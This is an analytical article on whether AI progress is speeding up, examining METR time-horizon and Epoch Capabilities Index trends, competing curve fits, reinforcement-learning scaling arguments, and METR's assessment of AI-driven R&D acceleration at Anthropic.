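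Lewis suspects that the scales changed in 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at the same time as reasoning models, and these benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with a separate set of longer ones. Steady progress could then seem to accelerate on both charts as models moved from the old tests to the new ones.

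WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no such join, and it showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation would predict. One benchmark is weak evidence, though, and Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. A better test would be to run models from before and after 2024 on the same set of tasks, including some that the older models can do and some that the newer ones can't.

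## Is AI progress steady, speeding up or levelling off?

If AI progress did speed up in 2024, the line on the chart could now keep its new slope, steepen again, fall back to its old slope or flatten. We can fit a curve for each possibility to the record so far, but the curves soon diverge. The table shows what each curve predicts for one year, starting from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and treating each doubling as equivalent to five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

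| What happens next | Time horizon after a year | Gain on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: a doubling every 3.6 months | 10 times as long | 17 points |
| Speeding up: twice that pace on average | 100 times as long | 33 points |
| Falling back: a doubling every seven months, as before 2024 | 3.3 times as long | 9 points |
| Levelling off: a logistic curve at its midpoint now | Less than twice as long | Less than 5 points |

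The last row follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so it can never quite double after that.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which curves would have predicted recent progress. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

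Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length, and "acceleration" means growth faster than exponential.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Shape |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One straight line |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line, with one bend if the data justify it |
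| Log-augmented linear | Steepens, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Steepens at a constant rate |
| Power law | Steepens at a rate that depends on a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | The slope itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | Rises to a vertical wall at a finite date |

To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months, measured on data that had not been used to fit the curve. Epoch AI ran the comparison on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and another with only the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

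Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, and these models have since improved two to three times as fast as the others. Because the time horizon's trend is fitted on a log scale, its doubling time is a half to a third as long for reasoning models.

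Results on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI attributes this to the benchmark giving models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not recently trained for. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI limits its finding to those fields. A computer can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the right one, so developers can score millions of attempts automatically and use the scores for reinforcement learning. They have targeted both fields. Business plans and literary criticism are harder to score automatically, and progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much, or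 at all.

The study is good evidence that the pace changed around 2024, but it doesn't show what kind of change it was. On each measure, several of the steepening curves did about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The reasoning split implies that progress will continue steadily at the higher speed, while the hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep accelerating until the formula no longer holds.

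The result also involves some hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its list of curves after reasoning models had appeared. A forecaster in January 2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for those models. Testing on later data guards against a curve that fits the past by accident, but it doesn't remove this hindsight.

None of the eight curves levels off. The five curved ones can only steepen, and only the two made from straight pieces could have shown a slowdown. All of Epoch AI's findings are therefore consistent with a future plateau.

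### A plateau that did not arrive

Two months earlier, Ge and colleagues had used the same kind of data to argue for a plateau. Their logistic curve has its midpoint in June 2025 and implies a ceiling, so we can test its forecast.

Ge and colleagues do not give a number for the ceiling, but we can work out an upper limit. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint and had a time horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original suite, which they used. Their curve has a mean squared error of 27, so it is typically off by about five minutes, and its value at the midpoint must have been below roughly 140 minutes. The ceiling is twice that value, so it must be below about 280 minutes, or 4 hours 40 minutes.

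METR had already measured a model above that. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in Ge and colleagues' dataset, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, The Decoder reported. METR published the figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. This one measurement proves little, because the uncertainty is large. On METR's enlarged suite, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

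Later models are harder to reconcile with the ceiling. METR's enlarged task suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55 per cent, to 214 minutes, so we have to raise the ceiling as well, to about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is still below the ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was later estimated at 16 hours or more.

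A second check, which doesn't depend on the ceiling, is the doubling time. A logistic curve's growth rate halves by its midpoint, so its doubling time should be twice as long there as at the start. The curve predicted a slowdown between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but the time horizon grew 3.4-fold in those six months. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, about half the seven months of METR's long-run trend.

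Ge and colleagues had a second and more interesting model, which treats the base model and reasoning as separate technologies:

h = γ₁·B·(1 + γ₂·R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning (zero for a model that doesn't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow a logistic curve over time. The fitted midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base models, shortly after the first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

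This model also underestimated progress. Carrying GPT-5's 214 minutes forward at one doubling every seven months gives about ten and a half hours for July 2026, and Opus 4.6 passed that in February. METR's long-run exponential was too low as well, so the early data led both sides to underestimate progress.

The statistical case for the two-part model was also weak from the start. Ge and colleagues tried three versions of it and compared their mean squared errors:

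| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 |
| Two parts, flexible curves | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 |

The logistic version scores best, but the third row gives reason to doubt the comparison. METR's single exponential is a special case of the two-part exponential model, in which γ₂ shrinks to zero. The two-part model therefore couldn't fit worse if both were fitted to and scored on the same measure, yet its error is more than eight times as large. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, then scored them on how well they reproduced the time horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

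They also presented their work as a warning that forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast to rely on, and their own curve became a good example of that fragility. METR avoids logistic curves for the same reason, since small differences in early data produce very different ceilings.

It could still be true that exponential growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new technologies. Neither the failed fits nor any measurement from 2026 contradicts this broader idea.

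### The argument over sigmoids

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who know that growth must stop tend to conclude, mistakenly, that it is stopping now. Its prime example is Ge and colleagues' forecast. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and the airspeed record has stood since ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But for years, UN forecasters wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters wrongly predicted that the growth in solar power was about to stop.

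Alexander thinks that the best forecasts come from understanding the process. For a process that we don't understand at all, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it runs for at least t more is then

T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. By his default assumption, it then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and only a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. He admits that he isn't sure what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI. But he argues that anyone who forecasts a plateau should either present a model of AI progress or explain why this default doesn't apply.

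The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander's rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change in 2024. By that count, the fast trend was about two and a half years old in late 2026, and the chance that it changes again within two years rises from 22 to 44 per cent. That change could be a speed-up or a slowdown. Lindy's law is therefore a reasonable answer to someone who is sure that AI progress is about to stall, but it gives little support for extrapolating the recent pace.

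A stronger answer is that we do understand part of the process, and this can matter a lot. In 2004, clock frequencies had been rising for about three decades, so by Lindy's law they had an even chance of rising for three more. They stalled almost immediately because transistors leaked current.

Money is the best-understood limit on AI progress. Lindy's law gives a median date of 2033 for the end of the trend, but budgets can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year until then. When budget growth slows, the time horizon should grow more slowly too, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. This is the kind of argument Alexander asks for, because it gives a cause and a rough date, around 2028 to 2030. It predicts longer doubling times rather than a ceiling, and it gives no reason to have expected a plateau in 2026.

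### Was the faster pace a one-off gain?

Some researchers accept that progress sped up in 2024 but expect the old pace to return. In their view, developers had found a new way to use computation, large-scale reinforcement learning, and started with so little of it that they could increase it many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. Once it makes up a large share of that cost, they can't do that again.

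Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose that reinforcement learning at first uses 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining. We can then work out what each tenfold increase does to the total:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
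| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| From 10 to 100 | From 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

The first step barely raises the total cost of training, while the last multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity, the start of the third row, in July 2025. That November, Ord estimated that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

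Ord also found that reinforcement learning gave poor returns. OpenAI had published two charts of its first reasoning model, o1, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model could use 100 times as much computation to think about each problem, its score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI gave it 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. That is about half the gain, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord roughly estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much.

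Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then an end to cheap gains. Developers could still let their models think for longer, but that raises the cost of every use, whereas they pay for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Ord's training curves do all come from OpenAI, and he says that other companies keep theirs confidential. But the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on those curves, only on the fact that reinforcement learning started at a small scale.

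Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) noted that the time horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. The data were consistent with a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth near the old rate. The paper forecast a doubling around every 170 days for the next two years or so.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even if it did, two years of faster growth would leave the time horizon about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, because two years contain 6.9 doublings at 3.5 months each but only 3.4 at seven months. AI would stay about two years ahead of the earlier trend.

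### What the data of late 2026 show

Redwood Research's forecast that time horizons would double every 170 days was too slow. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would have grown to about 11 hours by 8 May 2026, when METR listed Mythos at 16 hours or more.

In early 2026 the best evidence for a fade came from the 80 per cent time horizon. A reader of the LessWrong post observed that it had seemed to return to its old slope after o3. Metavert's figures show the same contrast between two models that came out less than three months apart:

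| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon became almost two and a half times as long, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by less than half. Some of the rapid rise at 50 per cent may have been noise. But the interval for Opus 4.6 at 80 per cent runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so this comparison can't establish a slowdown either.

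The fade has not appeared since then. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November. The ECI shows a similar pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted.

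The leading score rose 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. Before April 2024 it had risen about 8 points a year. If it had returned to that pace after GPT-5, the record in November 2026 would have been about 160.

These figures are weaker evidence that progress is speeding up again, because one model, Fable 5.2, accounts for most of the gap between the recent rate and Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. Without it, the rate since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year. The next few models may return to the trend.

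METR's study inside Anthropic has the same weakness. It found that Anthropic's own index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would make almost any later pace look like acceleration. Even TheZvi, who thinks progress is accelerating, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He finds the acceleration clear only when he adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

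Models have also improved at answering without writing out any reasoning first, so the gains have not come only from letting them think for longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 per cent time horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on their tasks, but even the bottom of their full range, 8 minutes, is ahead of the forecast for 2028.

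The pace may have held up because reinforcement learning had more room to grow than Ord thought, or because developers learned to get more from each operation they use for it. Another source of progress, such as AI's help with research, may instead have taken over as gains from reinforcement learning weakened. If so, the one-off explanation would be right about 2024 and 2025 but wrong about what came next. Its forecast could also still come true, since the LessWrong post allowed until 2027 for the old pace to return.

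A plateau is the least plausible possibility for now, and evidence from outside METR's suite supports this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

### What would separate the positions

One more record-breaking model would settle very little. After a year, steady growth and growth at the old pace would lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of three, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon alone spans a factor of more than ten. On the ECI, the two would differ by about 8 points, roughly Fable 5.2's lead over the models it overtook. To distinguish them, we would need several releases from different developers, spread over at least a year, and tasks hard enough that the best models still fail many of them.

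If AI progress were levelling off, the first sign would be doublings that take longer and longer. A score that flattens near 100 per cent isn't evidence of a plateau. It would be much stronger evidence if several generations of models kept failing the same difficult tasks despite more training compute.

We could conclude that progress is still speeding up only if the doubling time shortened at least twice, for example from 3.6 months to about two months and then to one. A single drop, such as the one in 2024, could just be a switch to a faster exponential.

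If the one-off explanation is right, progress should slow most in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning helped most, and change little on benchmarks like WeirdML, where it never sped up. Developers could make this much easier to test by publishing how much computation they use for reinforcement learning each year. If that amount stopped growing faster than the rest of their training computation and the ECI still rose by 15 points a year, a one-off increase in reinforcement learning could no longer explain the pace.

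## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

METR attributes Anthropic's faster pace to Claude now doing part of the research behind new versions of Claude. A better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and that one helps them even more. The end point of this process is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention.

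Help from AI speeds up progress, but progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. That depends on whether AI's help outweighs any increase in the difficulty of finding improvements. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as it was for chips, where research effort had to rise about 18-fold to sustain Moore's law.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress also describes this loop, if we count all research effort instead of only experiments:

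g = c·R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how quickly new gains become harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because of the extra effort, and divides it by 2^β, because the easier ideas are gone. The next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones take:

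| Exponents | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months |

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if added effort raises research output faster than new gains become harder to find. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under four years, so the growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff's toy model is the extreme case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

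Real research also needs experiments, and chips for experiments don't multiply just because algorithms improve. We can allow for this by splitting the loop into steps. Let each doubling of efficiency add σ doublings of research labour, and let each doubling of labour add a doublings of total research effort, where a is less than 1 because labour is only one of the inputs. Each doubling of total effort then buys λ/β doublings of efficiency before growth falls back to its old rate. The strength of the whole loop is the product

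r = σ·a·λ/β

and progress accelerates by itself only if r is greater than 1. With the exponents from the first row of the table and σ = 1, r is 1.5 if labour is all that matters, but 0.75 if labour and experiments matter equally.

A loop with r below 1 never runs away, but it still speeds up progress, and the speedup can be large. Each gain leads to a further gain r times as large, then one r² times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r) times the first gain. If human effort and computation keep growing at their old rates, algorithmic progress eventually settles at twice its old speed when r is 0.5, and at five times when r is 0.8.

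The chip industry had a loop like this for decades. Engineers used computers to lay out, simulate and check new chips, which then went into faster computers. But r must have been below 1, because a constant number of engineers wasn't enough to keep Moore's law going. Faster computers shortened the design work but did little to speed up building factories or finding better insulating materials. AI research has fewer such steps, and a language model can suggest what to try next, which chip-design software mostly left to engineers. Both differences are reasons to expect a stronger loop in AI, but they aren't enough to determine whether r is above 1.

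### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The data included scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

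METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it does not account for METR's choice of method. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

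METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic is using more compute than before, which contributes to progress, but an input that keeps growing at its old rate can't explain why progress has sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help the pace would now be about 1.2, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast with it.

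This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the reasoning METR was able to publish. A hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

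Outsiders can't check much more than that. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what Anthropic removed: estimates of the acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. The breakdown is the most serious loss, because it would help show how much of the faster progress came from better research rather than other inputs.

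METR points out weaknesses in the published part as well. AECI consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. AP reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may also have understated its progress. If the company had been improving a quarter faster than those scores showed, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

One reason to take METR's judgement seriously despite the missing evidence is that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The paper also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

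### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing estimates of its own acceleration since the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some of them in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the first two figures in this table, both from the same scores:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
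|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic, April, if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, November, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |

The first two rows differ so much because a trend that changes at Opus 4.6 depends on a single two-month jump to Mythos Preview. The later figures are based on more models and agree better with one another, but they are not independent because they all come from Anthropic's scores.

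The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. By that point, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

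Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

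In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

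Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its stock market listing documents said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether the published numbers meet the threshold depends on how we interpret the rule. The total acceleration is about twofold, but if AI is responsible for only 80 per cent of it, AI alone has not doubled the pace.

### Was Anthropic only catching up?

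The most interesting rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, which breaks the trend down by company. The industry's roughly twofold acceleration on the ECI in 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their trend steepened by a factor of about two in late 2025.

Each company has therefore sped up once. If help from AI had caused a second speedup on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. So nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

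This would explain why METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer, because the industry's earlier pace already included OpenAI's acceleration and the later increase was smaller by comparison. METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The comparison with OpenAI also weakens the argument that only AI's help can explain why the acceleration has lasted. OpenAI's pace doubled when AI agents were still too weak to do much research, and the faster pace continued. Whatever caused that could also explain a year of faster progress at Anthropic.

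But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed, whereas OpenAI's acceleration roughly coincided with its first reasoning model. The gap may be because Anthropic was slower to scale up reinforcement learning, but METR saw the company's data on this and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Catching up is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, and METR largely agrees that AI was not the only cause then. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right for the pace in October 2026, and the main reason to prefer METR's is that it had access to Anthropic's data.

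### How much faster do the researchers work?

If AI is responsible for the acceleration, it must be making researchers far more productive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

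Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For illustration, if research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else unchanged, eight times the code would double the output.

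Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is a fourfold increase in work done, and the cube root is about 1.6 instead of 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster people would have to work to produce the acceleration METR found. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, researchers would have to be a little less than four times as fast to produce the factor of about 1.6 that METR's figures attribute to AI. Cotra guessed that doubling the pace of progress would require them to be about ten times as fast. The staff's answer of 12 is higher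 than both, though Cotra is surprised by how close it is to hers.

Redwood Research considered even a fourfold speedup very unlikely for Mythos. If it became convinced of one, it would shorten its median forecast for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. If AI caused most of the acceleration, METR's result is therefore very surprising under both Redwood Research's model and Cotra's.

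Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

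For now, the need for people to choose and check projects limits how much AI can speed up its own development. If a researcher still has to spend a tenth of the original time choosing and checking each project, even an infinitely fast assistant can't make that researcher more than ten times as productive. Removing this limit would require AI that people trust to do the choosing and checking.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

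In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's study is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. Davidson thinks it is only moderate evidence that, once AI can do so, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

The case for the first is that AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and near-complete automation is plausible by the end of that year.

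For the second conclusion, Davidson goes through the steps of the loop, which correspond to the factors in r. The first step, σ, is how much research labour a more capable model provides. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour.

The next step, a, is how much that labour adds to research when computation for experiments grows no faster than before. Some economists have argued that the scarcer input limits the pace of research, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing. That view is wrong if labour has already doubled the pace of progress, but a milder version could still be right. If a team has more good ideas than it can test, writing experiments faster would help until its chips were always busy. After that, the wait for chips would limit its progress.

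Some methods may also have a clear advantage only at larger scales, as seems to have been the case with the Transformer. If many future discoveries are like this, researchers will need larger training runs to find them, however many AI assistants they have.

The last step, λ/β, is how much progress a given amount of research produces. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, for example through reinforcement learning, so he raises his estimate slightly. He also points out that people who doubt AI's role should raise theirs more, because if progress did speed up and extra AI labour was not the cause, ordinary research must have been more productive than they thought.

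That is correct for the recent past, but it is a weak reason to expect a runaway loop. Reinforcement learning may have been an unusually productive idea, and the next doubling of effort may not produce another as good. The higher estimate of a also depends on METR's attribution to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, AI labour has not yet doubled anything, and we know little about how soon a shortage of chips would hold it back.

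Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about the bottlenecks. It considers two main obstacles to acceleration with a fixed amount of computing power: the limited number of experiments researchers can run at once, and the months it takes to train each new model. Better algorithms could reduce both. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a three-month training run would need only about three weeks to produce an equally good model. But developers have usually used such gains to train a better model in the same time.

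METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed this part of the analysis.

Davidson concludes that it "could go either way" whether the loop sustains itself. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

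The next year of scores should help distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic's index rose about 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5, so 1.9 times that pace is about 29 points a year. A gain of about 29 points in the year to October 2027 would suggest the loop has settled at a higher speed, or that Anthropic had only been catching up. A much larger gain would be evidence of a stronger loop, but it wouldn't prove that r is above 1, because progress also speeds up for a while, then settles, when AI takes over more of the research.

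McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its speed and where it stands against its threshold. The report may not show conclusively what caused the acceleration. He says Anthropic decided not to share exactly what is driving it, because the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

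## Do higher scores mean that more useful work gets done?

A model may get far better at benchmark tasks without saving its users much time, because benchmarks leave out the parts of a job that take people longest. Similarly, Anthropic's programmers now merge eight times as much code as they did a few years ago, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast.

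### What the tests leave out

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to move a conference to another week. The assistant has to find out which speakers matter most, negotiate with the venue, notice that one of the dates is a public holiday, and judge when to consult the manager. A mistake could cost the company its deposit, and no program can check whether the new date was a good choice.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, noted that models at the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. METR thought capabilities were clearly rising very rapidly "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this translated into real-world impact.

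METR's tasks omit most of what makes the conference hard to move. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be explicit. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, and few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly. A single mistake rarely causes the model to fail, and the environment usually changes only when the model changes it.

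METR also rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. The low success rate is a good reason not to assume that a model with a two-hour time horizon can do any two-hour job. But it doesn't show whether models are improving more slowly on messy tasks than on tidier ones, and the models in the study are now well over a year old.

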